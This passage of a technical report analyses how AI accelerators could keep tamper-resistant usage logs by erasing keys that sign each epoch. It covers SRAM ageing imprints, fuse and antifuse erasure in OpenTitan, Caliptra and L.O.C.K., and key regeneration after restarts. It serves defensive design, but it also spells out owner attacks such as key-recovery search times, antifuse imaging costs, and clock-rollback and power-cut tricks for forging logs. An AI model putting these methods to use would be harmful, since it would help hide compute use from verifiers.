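Small differences in accuracy therefore have a large effect on the search time, and a key can still be safe when 93% of its bits have been read correctly. The times are typical values, because the number of errors varies. At 97.2% accuracy, a 256-bit key would contain about seven wrong bits on average. Trying every pattern of up to seven errors takes less than four hours and succeeds slightly more than half the time.

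The size of the search also depends on key length. Mahmod and Hicks estimated a search of about 2²³ keys for their 128-bit target, which takes a hundredth of a second at the same rate. Doubling the key length doubles the number of uncertain bits, which squares the number of keys to search.

Three things can help an attacker do better than the formula predicts. One is a record of the chip's original power-on state, which identifies the doubtful cells. Using such a record, Mahmod and Hicks cut their error rate from 2.8% to 1.27%. The table's top row is based on the lower rate.

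Error correction also helps the attacker. If the SRAM stores 32 check bits beside a 256-bit key, the cells holding them age too. An attacker who reads those check bits with 97.2% accuracy could remove up to 26 of the 47 bits of uncertainty about the key. Designers can avoid this by keeping log keys in flip-flops without check bits.

The third is a key with internal structure, such as the parity bits in the bank's DES keys. McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows 27% of the bits of an RSA private key, used for digital signatures, can reconstruct the whole key. An HMAC key consists of random bits with no such redundancy. This favours MACs over RSA signatures for a log, although a signature key may also have to stay on the chip for much longer.

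### A ten-minute key and a five-year secret

A chip that changes its key often gives each one little time to leave an imprint. The benefit is smaller than it sounds. According to *OptGM* (2025), a paper on reducing ageing in digital circuits, the threshold shift under continuous stress grows roughly as tⁿ, with n typically between 0.1 and 0.25 depending on the process. Compare a key that spends ten minutes in a new cell with a copy of the permanent root secret that spends five years there. The secret is there 263,000 times longer, but for n = 0.2 its imprint is only

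263,000^0.2 ≈ 12

times larger. The ratio is 3.5 for n = 0.1 and 23 for n = 0.25. Most of the shift comes early, so shortening the epochs does little to shrink it. A ten-minute key leaves 70% as large an imprint as an hour-long one.

Evolving keys get most of their protection from the keys that later replace them in the same cells. Each new key is effectively a random string of bits, so after five years each side of a cell has aged for about two and a half years. The difference between the two sides reflects thousands of keys at once.

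A worn transistor also reacts less to each new key. *OptGM* gives the shift after a new period of stress, beginning at time t₀, as

ΔV(t) = [K√(t − t₀) + ΔV(t₀)^(1/2n)]^(2n),

where K depends on temperature and electric field. With n = 0.2, ten minutes of stress adds about 86 times less shift to a transistor that has already had two and a half years of it than to a new one. This ignores recovery, but it agrees with the weaker imprints that Drewes and colleagues found in Amazon's older FPGAs.

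Later keys would hide earlier ones even from an attacker who could measure exactly how many times each cell had held a 1. If every key contributes equally to the measurement, whatever its age, the attacker would still need about 2²³⁴ guesses to find any one of the nine keys used over nine epochs. After three years of hourly epochs, the attacker would learn less than a hundredth of a bit about any particular key.

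Real imprints fade as the transistors recover, so the most exposed key is the one the chip has just replaced. If the owner takes the chip during epoch 5, K₄'s imprint has faded least, and the owner, who now knows K₅, can allow for K₅'s effect on the cells. However, working out K₄ opens only epoch 4 to forgery. Earlier keys would open more of the log, but each is harder to work out than the one after it. To get K₃ and forge epoch 3, for example, the owner would need to read a weaker imprint and allow for the effects of both K₄ and K₅.

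This protection fails if one key stays in place much longer than the rest. For example, a fault might leave the chip running for three weeks without closing an epoch. If epochs depend on the number of log entries, an owner could prolong one indefinitely by keeping the chip powered but idle. Calendar epochs prevent this. Storing the chip with the power off does no harm, because the transistors are not under stress.

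Accelerated ageing does not help an owner reach old keys. Stress affects the transistors that are on, so it imprints the value the cells hold at the time. If the owner overheats and overvolts the chip in epoch 5, they strengthen the imprint of K₅ and obscure whatever remained of K₄. As with a frozen chip, this counts as a compromise in epoch 5. Tisha and colleagues did use ageing to reconstruct a chip's original state, but it removed the old imprint instead of strengthening it.

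To read an imprint from the power-on state, the owner also has to restart the chip, which wipes the live key. They could recover K₅ and forge the log from epoch 5 onwards, but freezing the chip would have let them do the same without waiting for days.

Constant use of the same value also wears the circuits that process it. Gutmann describes how fast-moving electrons lodge in a transistor's insulation and how currents gradually shift the metal atoms in wires. He was concerned about private keys that accelerators feed through the same circuits up to trillions of times a day. An HMAC engine that receives a new key every hour does not build up such a pattern, except from a root secret or other long-lived key that uses the same engine.

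### Keeping the wear even

Long-lived secrets need the most protection against imprinting. On a logging chip, these might include a register copy of the root secret and the wrapping key that encrypts backups of the log key. A key in battery-backed memory is a particular concern because the memory's cells are under stress even when the rest of the chip is off.

Gutmann recommends inverting the stored bits periodically, for instance once a minute. A flag records whether the key is inverted, and the chip corrects for it before each use. Each side of the cell then ages for half the time. Even irregular inversion seems to help. When McMahan and colleagues inverted one write in five, they could extract much less information than in their main tests, though they had too little data for a firm conclusion.

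Inversion may not balance the wear perfectly even when a bit spends equal time in both states, because 0s left a longer-lasting imprint than 1s in the 16-nanometre wiring that Drewes and colleagues tested. Mahmod and Hicks raise the more serious objection that the high voltage in their attack stops the processor, so it cannot invert anything. For a log key, however, the attacker gains only the current key or its inverse, and inversion has already protected the earlier keys.

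Gutmann also suggests moving a key around in memory and overwriting each old location. This limits how long any cell holds the key, but it gives the chip more places to wipe. Drewes and colleagues warn that spreading an imprint over a larger area might make it easier to exploit. They also recommend changing keys regularly, which a forward-secure log already does.

Random masking, which OpenTitan uses, splits a key into shares and makes a partial reading less useful. If an attacker reads each of two shares with 97.2% accuracy, combining them gives the key with only 94.6% accuracy. That leaves 78 bits of uncertainty, compared with 47 for an unmasked key read with 97.2% accuracy. The chip can also change the mask every minute by combining the same fresh random bits with both shares.

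Even if the mask changes, an attacker who could measure both cells precisely enough could read the key by comparing them. The two shares hold the same value where the key bit is 0 and opposite values where it is 1. Sixty random masks will rarely put a cell in each state exactly 30 times, so over an hour each cell typically spends about eight minutes longer in one state than the other. Both cells favour the same state if the key bit is 0 and opposite states if it is 1.

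A designer can close this gap by using each random mask and then its inverse for the same length of time, so that every cell spends exactly half its time in each state. The chip does not need a flag, because inverting both shares leaves the key unchanged.

Other defences aim to prevent the attacker from reading an imprint or speeding one up. Clearing memory at start-up, the defence that stops Volt Boot, also overwrites the power-on state. Mahmod and Hicks calculate that clearing the 320 kilobytes of SRAM in one microcontroller would take 640 microseconds. But some chips use their power-on state as a fingerprint or a source of random numbers, so the designer would have to exempt a separate block of memory from clearing. Clearing does not repair the wear, and an attacker with laboratory equipment may still be able to measure it.

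A chip can also wipe its keys when the voltage goes too high. One of the 13 devices cleared its SRAM when the core supply rose above 2.3 volts, compared with a normal level of about 1.2 volts. An attacker could still speed up the ageing by using a voltage between those levels for longer. The limit cannot be very close to the normal voltage, because a processor's supply fluctuates with its workload.

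### Storing a key so that a trace is useless

*How to Protect Yourself without Perfect Shredding* (Canetti, Eiger and colleagues, 2008) shows how to convert any secure protocol that relies on perfect erasure into one that tolerates partial erasure. The converted protocol stores each secret in a longer form that the chip can still compute with, but that becomes useless once part of it is erased.

*The Paradigm of Partial Erasures* (Lim, 2008) gives the detailed model of partial erasure. When the chip erases m bits, an attacker can still obtain any function of them whose output is at most φm bits long. The leakage fraction φ is 0 if erasure is perfect and 1 if nothing is erased. The function may be the worst possible one for the designer, and it can combine many neighbouring bits instead of returning individual ones. The model therefore covers cases where repeated overwriting erases no more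 than a single overwrite.

One way to build the longer form is with *universal hashing*, which uses a simple hash function chosen at random from a suitable family. The chip stores a long random string R and computes the key by hashing R whenever it needs it. Suppose R has L bits and an attacker later recovers φL bits of information about it. At least (1 − φ)L bits remain unknown. A standard result says that if this exceeds the key length by about 128 bits, the attacker can distinguish the key from a random one with an advantage of at most about 2⁻⁶⁴. For a 256-bit key, L must therefore be at least 384/(1 − φ):

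| Share of information that survives erasure | Bits the chip must store |
|---|---|
| 50% | 768 |
| 82% | About 2,100 |
| 90% | 3,840 |
| 99% | 38,400 |

The 82% row corresponds roughly to a reading with 97.2% accuracy, which left the attacker with a 39-hour search when the key was stored without this encoding. The encoding ensures that the attacker learns practically nothing, but it requires about eight times as many memory cells. Lim proves that some extra storage is unavoidable and that the general method uses close to the minimum.

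The encoding can work with a chain of HMAC keys. At the end of an epoch, the chip computes the next key as usual, then picks a new random string that hashes to it. With a suitable hash, the chip can choose most of the string freely and calculate the rest. The verifier needs only the keys, so the strings never have to leave the chip.

In *Memory Erasability Amplification*, Camenisch, Enderlein and Maurer describe each memory by how much of its deleted data an adversary can still obtain, then build memories that erase well from ones that erase badly. One of their tools is the *all-or-nothing transform*, which Canetti, Dodis and colleagues studied in depth in *Exposure-Resilient Functions and All-Or-Nothing Transforms*. Anyone with the whole transformed value can easily recover the original value, but someone missing enough of its bits learns nothing useful about the original.

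Splitting a key into several random shares is a simple example, because the key stays hidden if even one share is missing. Splitting also helps when an attacker reads every share with some errors, because the errors accumulate. With eight shares, each read at 97.2% accuracy, the attacker gets 82% of the key's bits right, which leaves 177 bits of uncertainty about the key.

All these methods still need a place where the key appears in full, because HMAC has to use it. Lim assumes that the processor has a few small registers that erase perfectly. That assumption is reasonable against ageing, because the full key would spend less than a microsecond at a time in the HMAC engine and other data would soon follow it through the same circuits. The assumption does not hold against an attacker who stops the clock while the full key is in the engine.

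The thousands of keys that follow an hourly log key already give it much of the same protection. The extra storage makes more sense for a wrapping key that has to stay in battery-backed memory for months. That memory can easily hold a few thousand more bits, and anyone who recovered the key could unlock every backup that the chip encrypted with it.

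## Fuses as a store for keys that must be destroyed

Fuses are usually the only memory on a leading-edge accelerator that keeps a key through a power cut without a battery. Each fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a chip can destroy a key by blowing every fuse that is still 0, but it cannot then store another key in the same fuses. Whether that is good enough for a usage log depends on how much of the key an owner can recover from the blown fuses and how many keys the chip has room for.

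### How a fuse changes from 0 to 1

A *metal fuse* is a thin wire that melts and breaks when a large current passes through it. A *silicide fuse* is a strip of silicon coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that conducts better than silicon alone. A large current pushes the coating towards one end of the strip. The silicon underneath still conducts, but much less well. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) cites a design whose resistance rises from 150 ohms to more than 3,000.

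An *antifuse* has two conductors separated by a thin insulating layer. A pulse of roughly 6 to 10.5 volts ruptures the layer, and the antifuse then conducts. Modern antifuses use a transistor's gate oxide as the insulator, which can be as thin as a nanometre. The fragility of such thin oxide keeps embedded flash off advanced chips, but it is what allows an antifuse to work. Manufacturers can include antifuses without extra production steps.

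Blown metal and silicide fuses are visible in a scanning electron microscope once the layers above them are removed, but a rupture in gate oxide is too small to see this way.

Storing a random 256-bit key blows about 128 fuses, one for each 1 bit. If a chip wrote K₄ over K₃, the result would have a 1 wherever either key had one. It would match neither key, but every remaining 0 would reveal a 0 in K₃. Fuse controllers normally reject such a write. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) warns that programming a word twice may damage the memory, so the controller first checks that the word is blank. Flash, by contrast, can be used again after it is scrubbed, which Microchip does with several rounds of erasing and programming.

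### Hard epoch keys in storage drives

The closest precedent for a series of destructible fuse keys comes from storage drives. Cloud companies often destroy their old drives because they do not trust a drive to erase its own encryption keys. To change that, the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, wrote a specification called L.O.C.K., which extends Caliptra. According to OCP (2025), Google and Microsoft have committed to it for their storage products, though nobody had implemented the firmware when the specification came out. The specification assumes an adversary at least as capable as the owner of an AI chip, possibly a nation state, who may steal a drive, take it apart, run their own firmware on it and study all its design documents.

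A L.O.C.K. drive encrypts its data with media keys, which it can load only while two *epoch keys* exist. The *soft epoch key* is in flash, so firmware can replace it often. The *hard epoch key* comes from a random 256-bit seed in fuses. Destroying either epoch key makes all the data unreadable, but destroying the hard one gives more assurance because a laboratory might recover a deleted key from flash.

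The manufacturer provides between 4 and 16 fuse slots. Each slot starts blank, receives a random seed, and ends as all ones. To wipe the drive and start a new epoch:

1. Firmware erases the soft key from flash and clears the media keys from the encryption engine.
2. It blows every remaining fuse in the current slot.
3. It writes a random seed into the next blank slot.
4. After a power cycle, the boot code reads the new seed, and Caliptra combines it with the chip's root secret to compute the new hard key.
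5. Firmware writes a new soft key.

OCP's rules let firmware destroy a seed only after erasing the soft key, and create a soft key only when a hard key is available. A likely reason is that the hard key stays in Caliptra's key vault until the power cycle, so blowing its fuses does not lock the data immediately, whereas erasing the soft key does.

Caliptra computes the hard key in its permanent boot code, using secrets that later firmware cannot reach. An attacker who has copied an old seed and taken over the firmware still cannot make the chip compute the old hard key again.

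When every slot is all ones, the drive can blow one more fuse bit to enter a permanent mode in which Caliptra computes the hard key from a seed of all zeros. The drive remains useful, and firmware can still wipe the data by erasing the soft key, but there are no more seeds to destroy. A usage log should not have such a mode, because the key would be the same after every restart and anyone who extracted the root secret could compute it.

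L.O.C.K. can also report the hard key's state and the number of erasures left in a signed message that includes a fresh number supplied by the requester. The Trusted Computing Group, a standards body, was still developing the message's format.

### What a log would have to change

A logging chip could use one fuse seed per epoch. With an HMAC chain, an owner who learns one key can compute the next. Fresh random seeds prevent this, but the verifier cannot compute the next key either, so the chip would have to send the verifier each new key in encrypted form. The manufacturer could instead write all the seeds to the fuses in advance and give the verifier a copy, but an owner who read the fuses once would then have every later key.

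A soft key would add little, because an accelerator's owner can copy the flash before the chip erases it, so a log would have to rely on the fuses.

The larger difference is that the owner of a logging chip benefits if the old key survives, so the order to destroy it would have to come from hardware, or from firmware that the owner can neither change nor delay. A cloud company wants its drive to erase the key before a thief gets hold of it, so OCP can let the drive's firmware give the order.

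The owner might also use up the slots on purpose. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reset during programming can corrupt fuse values, but treats this as a minor concern because nearly all programming happens in a secure factory. But epoch seeds would be written in the owner's building, where the owner can cut the power during programming. OCP excludes attacks by a physically present attacker who only wants to make the drive unusable. A logging chip has to deal with such attacks, for example by refusing AI work once it has no slots left.

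### Blowing a key word by word

OpenTitan's fuse controller can destroy the contents of a *partition*, a group of fuses with its own access rules. ZeroRISC developed this feature, and Caliptra has a closely related controller. A partition for a 256-bit key would have four 64-bit words for the key, one for an integrity value, and one for a *marker* showing that erasure has begun. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, a reference for Caliptra's boot code, lists eight slots for hard-epoch-key seeds and recommends 384 bits for each, which is also six 64-bit words.

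OpenTitan describes the procedure as follows:

1. Software orders the controller to zeroize the marker.
2. It gives the same order for each of the other words. The controller blows one word at a time because, as ZeroRISC notes, blowing fuses takes a lot of charge.
3. For every word, the controller turns off error correction and blows the check bits too.
4. The controller returns a result, and software can repeat the order if too few fuses blew.
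5. Software resets the controller.

The check bits must also be destroyed because they contain information about the key. A second, practical reason is that the correct check bits for a word of all ones may include a 0 where a fuse has already blown, and the memory would reject that as an error.

The controller sets the marker before erasing the key in case the power fails. If it began with the key and stopped after two words, the partition would contain 128 ones followed by 128 bits of the old key, and the chip could still use that value as a key. With the marker already set, the controller treats the partition as erased when it next starts.

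This protects against accidents better than against an owner. Unlike the flag in Microchip's flash procedure, a fuse marker cannot be cleared, so it looks the same whether or not the erasure finished. If an owner cut the power just after the marker blew, the chip would treat K₃ as destroyed even though every bit of it was still in the fuses. A designer could add a second marker that blows after the erasure, and have the boot code finish the erasure if only the first marker is blown.

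Because of manufacturing variation, some fuses never blow. If the controller required a perfect marker, one faulty fuse could make an erased partition look usable. ZeroRISC therefore lets the chipmaker choose a threshold. Its example is more than 90%, which means at least 58 blown fuses in a 64-bit marker. A few faulty fuses in the key do little harm. If 26 of a 256-bit key's fuses stayed at 0, an attacker could infer at most those 26 bits and would still have almost 230 to guess.

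The old key also survives in registers. In OpenTitan, the controller reads secret partitions once at power-up and keeps unscrambled copies in flip-flops, where the rest of the chip can use them. Blowing the fuses does not change these copies, which is why the procedure ends with a reset. If a logging chip destroyed K₃'s fuses at the end of epoch 3 but did not reset the controller until epoch 5, an owner who froze the chip in between would find K₃ in the flip-flops. A designer could clear the copy immediately, but would have to suspend the background check that compares it with its integrity value, because the mismatch would otherwise trigger a fatal alert.

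Except in L.O.C.K., designers treat erasing keys from fuses as an end-of-life procedure. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for example, describes clearing partitions after a device is decommissioned. A forward-secure log would require routine erasure while the chip is still in use.

### What the controllers report

After each erase command, OpenTitan's controller returns the number of fuses in the word that are set. A 64-bit word of a random key has about 32 ones, so a result near 32 means the command had no effect, and a result of 63 means one fuse is still 0. According to its *Zeroization Programmer's Guide*, Caliptra's controller returns a word of all ones even if some bits are stuck at 0. Software can therefore tell that the command finished, but not how many fuses are set.

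OpenTitan's count is the better choice for a log, because the worst failure is an owner preventing erasure, rather than an occasional faulty fuse. Blowing a fuse takes far more voltage or current than ordinary logic, so an owner who weakened the supply at the right moment might keep whole words from changing. A count would expose that, unless the owner also interfered with the count. OpenTitan says the count confirms erasure only in the absence of malicious tampering. ZeroRISC checked its design with simulated tests, which can show that the controller gives the right commands but not how real fuses behave on a weak supply.

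The count leaks a little information. If an erasure fails completely, the count reveals how many ones each word contains, which is about 4 bits of information per word, or 16 bits for a 256-bit key.

### Reading antifuses in a laboratory

Vendors have promoted antifuses as safe even from a well-equipped laboratory. Zonenberg and colleagues quote one claim that the memory's state is "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack or reverse engineering techniques". The claim had some basis, because the ruptured oxide is visible only under a transmission electron microscope, and preparing and imaging the samples takes about a day and several thousand dollars per bit. Reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

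The researchers, who work at the security company IOActive, looked for electrical conduction instead of damage. They scanned the bare chip with an ion beam, an established failure-analysis technique in which blown cells appear brighter because they let the charge drain away. They targeted the RP2350, a 40-nanometre Raspberry Pi microcontroller with a widely used Synopsys antifuse memory. They imaged a block of 4,096 antifuses in about an hour, not counting most of the preparation.

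IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on practice chips, then one or two days for each target. The equipment costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent it out for around $200 an hour.

Cells on this chip share contacts in pairs, so the method's image shows only whether at least one of the two has blown. A key is still fully readable if the cells paired with it are blank, which the researchers think is common. Storing the key's complement in the paired cells makes every pair look blown, though the researchers expect that further work could defeat this. IOActive believes the method applies broadly but had not tried it on other vendors' antifuses or other process generations, so it is unproven on a 4-nanometre-class accelerator.

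It also destroys the chip. IOActive concludes that products with a different key in each device face little additional risk. That is roughly right for a usage log, because hiding a run on ten thousand accelerators would destroy all of them and take a single laboratory 27 to 55 years, though several laboratories could share the work. But an owner may not need an ion beam, since another researcher extracted fuse contents from the same microcontroller with fault injection, which disturbs a running chip to make it misbehave.

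Encrypting the data in the fuses helps somewhat. OpenTitan scrambles its secret partitions, so an image of the fuses does not directly show the stored key. However, the scrambling key is part of the circuit design and is the same in every chip, so an attacker who works it out once can use it on all of them.

Designers should therefore assume that a determined owner can read a live fuse key. In the forgery game, that is a compromise in the current epoch, which forward security allows for. The security of older epochs depends on whether the destroyed slots still contain any trace of their keys.

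### Telling old ones from new ones

A destroyed slot contains 256 ones, but about half of those fuses blew when the chip wrote the key and the rest when it destroyed the key, perhaps months later. An attacker who could tell the two groups apart would recover the key. Neither Zonenberg and colleagues nor OCP reports testing whether this is possible. OCP calls it "highly difficult" to recover secrets from a zeroized fuse bank, but gives no measurements.

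The groups might differ if the chip was hotter or its power supply slightly weaker on the second occasion. The zeroize command also covers a whole word, so in some memories the fuses that were already 1 may receive a second pulse while the others receive their first. In a silicide fuse, a second pulse might move more of the coating, and the result could be visible under a microscope.

On the other hand, blown cells probably vary a good deal anyway, and the difference would have to stand out from that variation. The ion-beam image does not seem sensitive enough. Zonenberg and colleagues had not managed to distinguish pairs with two blown cells from pairs with one, which should differ much more. An attacker could instead measure each cell's resistance with microscopic probes, which is slow but practical for a few hundred cells at a known position.

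As with imprints in SRAM, the attacker would also have to sort nearly every fuse correctly, because even 93% accuracy would not be enough to recover the key. A chipmaker could find out how much of a destroyed key its own fuses reveal by writing random keys to test chips, destroying the keys after various delays, and measuring every cell. Until someone does this, a cautious designer could store a longer random string and hash it to get the key. At least 384 bits of the string must stay unknown to the attacker, 256 for the key and 128 as a safety margin. If up to half the information might survive, the string needs 768 bits, three times as many fuses as the key alone.

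### How many keys fit

A log with hourly epochs needs 43,800 keys over five years. At 256 bits each, that is 11.2 million fuses. The RP2350's array has 98,304, enough for 384 keys if it stored nothing else, so the log would fill it in 16 days. Five years of keys would need about 114 such arrays.

| Fuse store | Keys | Length of each epoch over five years |
|---|---|---|
| L.O.C.K., fewest slots | 4 | 15 months |
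| Caliptra's reference layout | 8 | 7.5 months |
| L.O.C.K., most slots | 16 | 3.75 months |
| 98,304 fuses, with an integrity value and marker for each key | 256 | 7.1 days |
| 98,304 fuses, keys only | 384 | 4.8 days |
| 11.2 million fuses, keys only | 43,800 | 1 hour |

Even with 128-bit keys, the hourly log would need 5.6 million fuses, which is still too many. A cleverer encoding would not help much either. To protect each old epoch, the chip has to destroy about as many unknown bits as an attacker should have to guess, and each fuse can lose its bit only once.

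Hourly fuse epochs would also require resetting the security block every hour, because the old key stays in the controller's flip-flops until a reset. A quarterly reset is a minor inconvenience, but hourly resets would interrupt the logging.

Fuses can therefore hold keys for epochs that last months, such as the time between two inspections. Sixteen slots would give a chip a new key every quarter for four years. A dedicated array as large as the RP2350's could support weekly epochs, but this would require many more fuses and a weekly reset. Hourly keys have to evolve in registers, which a chip can overwrite any number of times.

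Fuses are far better for counting epochs than for storing epoch keys, because each step of the count uses up only one fuse. CHIPS Alliance's reference fuse layout for Caliptra includes a 256-fuse counter of this kind. Counting hourly epochs for five years would take 43,800 fuses, less than half of the RP2350's array. Keeping three copies of each bit to guard against faulty fuses would raise the total to 131,400.

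## Restarts and root secrets that can regenerate old keys

Erasing an old key is useless if the chip can compute it again. A chip that evolves its log key in registers loses that key whenever the power goes off, so it needs a key when it restarts. The obvious source is the root secret in its fuses, which never changes.

### How a restart undoes erasure

Four facts about a logging accelerator combine to cause the problem:

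1. The current chain key is in registers or SRAM, so a power cut destroys it.
2. The log has to continue when the power returns, under a key that the verifier can recognise.
3. The only secret left on the chip is the root secret, which the factory programmed and locked.
4. A fixed calculation on the same secret gives the same result every time.

The chip therefore derives K₀ again after every restart. Anyone who reads the root secret can also derive K₀ and compute every later key in the chain from it. Computing three years of hourly keys takes 26,280 HMACs, or about 26 microseconds at a billion HMACs a second. An attacker with the root secret can therefore forge log entries for any epoch, even if the chip perfectly erased K₁ and every later key.

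The owner can exploit a restart without extracting anything from the chip. Suppose they train in January and cut the power on 1 February. If the chip takes the time from the host when it restarts, the owner can set the clock back to 1 January and let the chip idle for 744 hours, the length of January. The chip will then produce a second January log that shows no work, and the log's tags will be valid because the chip made them with the same keys.

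Counting restarts in fuses would stop this trick, because the chip could compute K₀ from the root secret and the count, so that each restart began a different chain. But the count is not secret, so someone with the root secret could still regenerate old keys by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. To prevent that, the chip needs a secret that changes and whose old values it can destroy. Caliptra can keep such a secret between power cycles only in fuses. OCP notes that Caliptra lacks direct access to rewritable storage, which would make it difficult even to count how often it had used a key.

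### Boot chains that start from the same root

Many chips derive their keys at start-up with a standard method called DICE. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes it as follows:

1. After a reset, a small trusted routine hashes the first code that the chip is about to run.
2. It combines this hash with the root secret, for example as HMAC(root secret, hash of the code). The result is the *compound device identifier* (CDI).
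3. It blocks access to the root secret and erases any remnants from memory.
4. It passes the CDI to the code and starts it.

If malware replaces the code, the hash changes and the malware gets a different CDI. Later code cannot access the root secret, but this block lasts only until the next reset, when the routine runs again and gives the same chip with the same code the same CDI. Repeating the CDI helps prove the chip's identity, but it would also regenerate a log key derived from the CDI.

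The Trusted Computing Group recommends making a leaked CDI obsolete, for instance by updating the code. This protects the chip's future identity but not its old log, because someone with the root secret can still regenerate the old CDI by combining that secret with the hash of the old code, which is public or easy to obtain.

OpenTitan's chain has more stages. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the first stage combines the root key in fuses with a secret built into the circuits, a hash of the boot code, and the device's state. Later stages add two seeds from on-chip flash. The chip cannot return to an earlier stage until it restarts.

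OpenTitan's newer key manager has a command that reloads the root key into a slot without a restart, unless software has locked the command. Firmware could then repeat the original inputs to recreate K₁ inside the hardware and tag entries with it. Another lock blocks the hardware's own inputs until the next reset, to prevent later software from reconstructing earlier keys. A logging chip should set both locks during start-up, though neither helps after the next reset.

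CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1 of the boot code, follows the same pattern. On a cold reset, such as when the power comes on, the boot code loads the root secret into the key vault, derives the manufacturer's identity from it, and clears the secret. It then mixes in a second fuse value, *field entropy*, clears that value, and finally mixes in measurements of the firmware. Warm resets and firmware updates skip these steps. Field entropy protects against some supply-chain attacks, but the device's owner programs it, so the owner of a logging chip would know it.

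Caliptra also has a *key ladder*, which derives keys in the opposite direction from a log's key chain. Each security version of the firmware has its own key, and the key for version 5 yields the key for version 4 but not for version 6. New firmware can therefore read data that older firmware encrypted, while old firmware with a known flaw cannot read newer data. If a designer reused the ladder for a log, with epochs in place of versions, anyone with the current key could derive the key for every past epoch.

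Proteus, a logging scheme published by Goutam and colleagues, has a similar weakness, although its keys protect privacy rather than integrity. It replaces the encryption key every day and deletes the old one. But the device also stores the root key R₀ from which the daily chain began, and recomputes earlier keys from it when the user shares old logs. The device mixes a fresh secret into the root key and deletes the old version only at an export, so someone who obtained R₀ could recompute the keys for every day since the last export.

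Destroying the root secret would make K₀ impossible to recompute. CHIPS Alliance provides a command that destroys the secret by blowing its remaining fuses. But a chip without its root secret could no longer prove that a log was its own. A logging chip should therefore keep the root secret for identification and get its log keys from something else.

### A new random key at every start

The chip can generate a random K₀ each time it starts, encrypt it to the verifier's public key, and sign the message with its identity key. Nobody can recompute that K₀ from the root secret. If the log uses signatures, the chip generates a new key pair and signs a certificate for the new public key.

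Storage drives with OCP's L.O.C.K. already use temporary keys in this way. At start-up, each drive generates random key pairs for receiving secrets. A certificate links each public key to the drive's DICE identity, and a cold reset destroys the private keys.

The identity key does not have to stay in memory. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on repairing compromised internet-connected devices, describes a common arrangement in which the first code to run at startup derives an identity key pair and a second key pair. The code signs a certificate for the second key with the identity key, then removes what it no longer needs before other software runs. However, it derives the identity key from the root secret at every start, so anyone who reads the root secret can derive the identity key too.

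An owner who steals a chip's identity key can certify sessions that never happened. If the owner reads the root secret in December, they can compute the identity key and use it to sign a certificate for a new random key, with a start date of 1 January. They can then use the new key to tag a fake log that shows the chip idle for all 744 hours of January, and withhold the real log. The verifier sees a valid certificate and a log that matches it, even though the owner has not broken any of the real January keys.

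The verifier can prevent this by registering each key when the chip starts using it. The verifier then rejects a certificate that first appears in December if it is used to support logs from the previous January. If the cluster has no outside connection, the owner can instead publish a 32-byte hash of the chip's signed start message, which commits the owner to the key without revealing it. One hash can cover the messages of ten thousand chips.

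Certificates could also form a chain, with each session's key used to sign a certificate for the next. But *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for digital identifiers whose keys change, explains that a thief with the current key can sign a rival key change, leaving two histories that both pass verification. KERI's remedy is to commit to the next key in advance. A logging chip would then have to keep the next private key through the power cut, which it cannot do.

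Random keys also make security depend on the random number generator, which the owner could try to influence by controlling the chip's voltage and temperature while it starts. The boot code in CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra sets up health tests that by default fail if a source repeats the same bit 41 times in a row, or produces too many or too few ones. These tests catch a stuck or heavily biased generator, but may miss one whose output looks random and is still predictable to the owner.

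### Encrypted copies outside the chip

The chip can encrypt its current key and save it to flash on the circuit board instead of starting a new chain. The owner can copy the flash every hour. If the chip calculates the encryption key from the root secret in a fixed way, reading the root secret once is enough to decrypt every copy, including the one that contains K₁.

*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) solved this problem for encrypted phone backups. It uses hardware security modules, which are small tamper-resistant computers that hold keys. Each module needs a secret key of more than 64 megabytes, but even expensive modules can store only one or two megabytes. The module therefore keeps one small key inside and stores everything else on the provider's untrusted servers, in a tree where each key encrypts the two below it.

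To delete an item, the module discards the key that decrypts it, chooses new keys for the levels of the tree above it, and replaces the small key stored inside the module. A provider that saved every old ciphertext and later breaks into the module still cannot read the item, because the old small key no longer exists. Without the tree, the module would have to re-encrypt all 64 megabytes for each deletion, which Dauterman and colleagues report would take 48 minutes on a $20 device. The tree increases throughput by a factor of about 4,400.

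A log needs to save only one chain key at a time, so a single wrapping key can stand in for the tree. But the chip must replace and erase the wrapping key at every epoch and keep the latest one through a power cut. The modules in the SafetyPin prototype have flash inside the processor chip for this, which accelerators usually lack. Encryption therefore reduces the amount of rewritable storage an accelerator needs, but the accelerator still needs some.

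The owner can also restore an old backup. If the chip accepts a saved copy of K₃, it will resume at epoch 3 and produce a second version of the log. A fuse counter can prevent this if the chip blows one fuse per backup, labels the backup with the count, and rejects any backup with a label below the current count. Daily backups would use 1,825 fuses in five years. Even with the counter, an owner with the wrapping key can still decrypt the old copy elsewhere.

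### Fuse seeds for long epochs

At the start of each quarter, the chip could compute a first key from the root secret and a destructible fuse seed, as L.O.C.K. drives do. It could then evolve the key every hour in registers.

A restart within the quarter returns the chip to the quarter's first key. An owner who reads the root secret and the live seed can therefore forge logs for the whole current quarter, up to about 2,190 hourly epochs. They cannot forge logs for an earlier quarter if they can learn nothing about its seed from its blown fuses.

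Destroying the seed adds nothing if an inspector collects the log on the last day of every quarter. Quarterly seeds are useful when inspections are yearly, or when an inspection might be cancelled.

### Memory that survives a power cut

With battery-backed memory, the chain doesn't have to restart as long as the battery keeps working. The chip powers up with K₅ and continues to K₆, and no log key can be derived from the root secret. But the owner can disconnect the battery or let it run down, and the chip then needs another way to get a key.

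A long outage also gives a key time to leave an imprint in the memory that holds it. Suppose K₅ sits in battery-backed memory for three weeks while the rest of the chip is off. If the owner recovers it from the worn transistors in epoch 900, they can derive the later keys from it and forge every log entry from epoch 5 onward. The chip can invert the stored bits to even out the wear. It can also mix a fresh secret from the verifier into the key chain when the power returns, so that a recovered K₅ lets the owner forge only entries from before that point.

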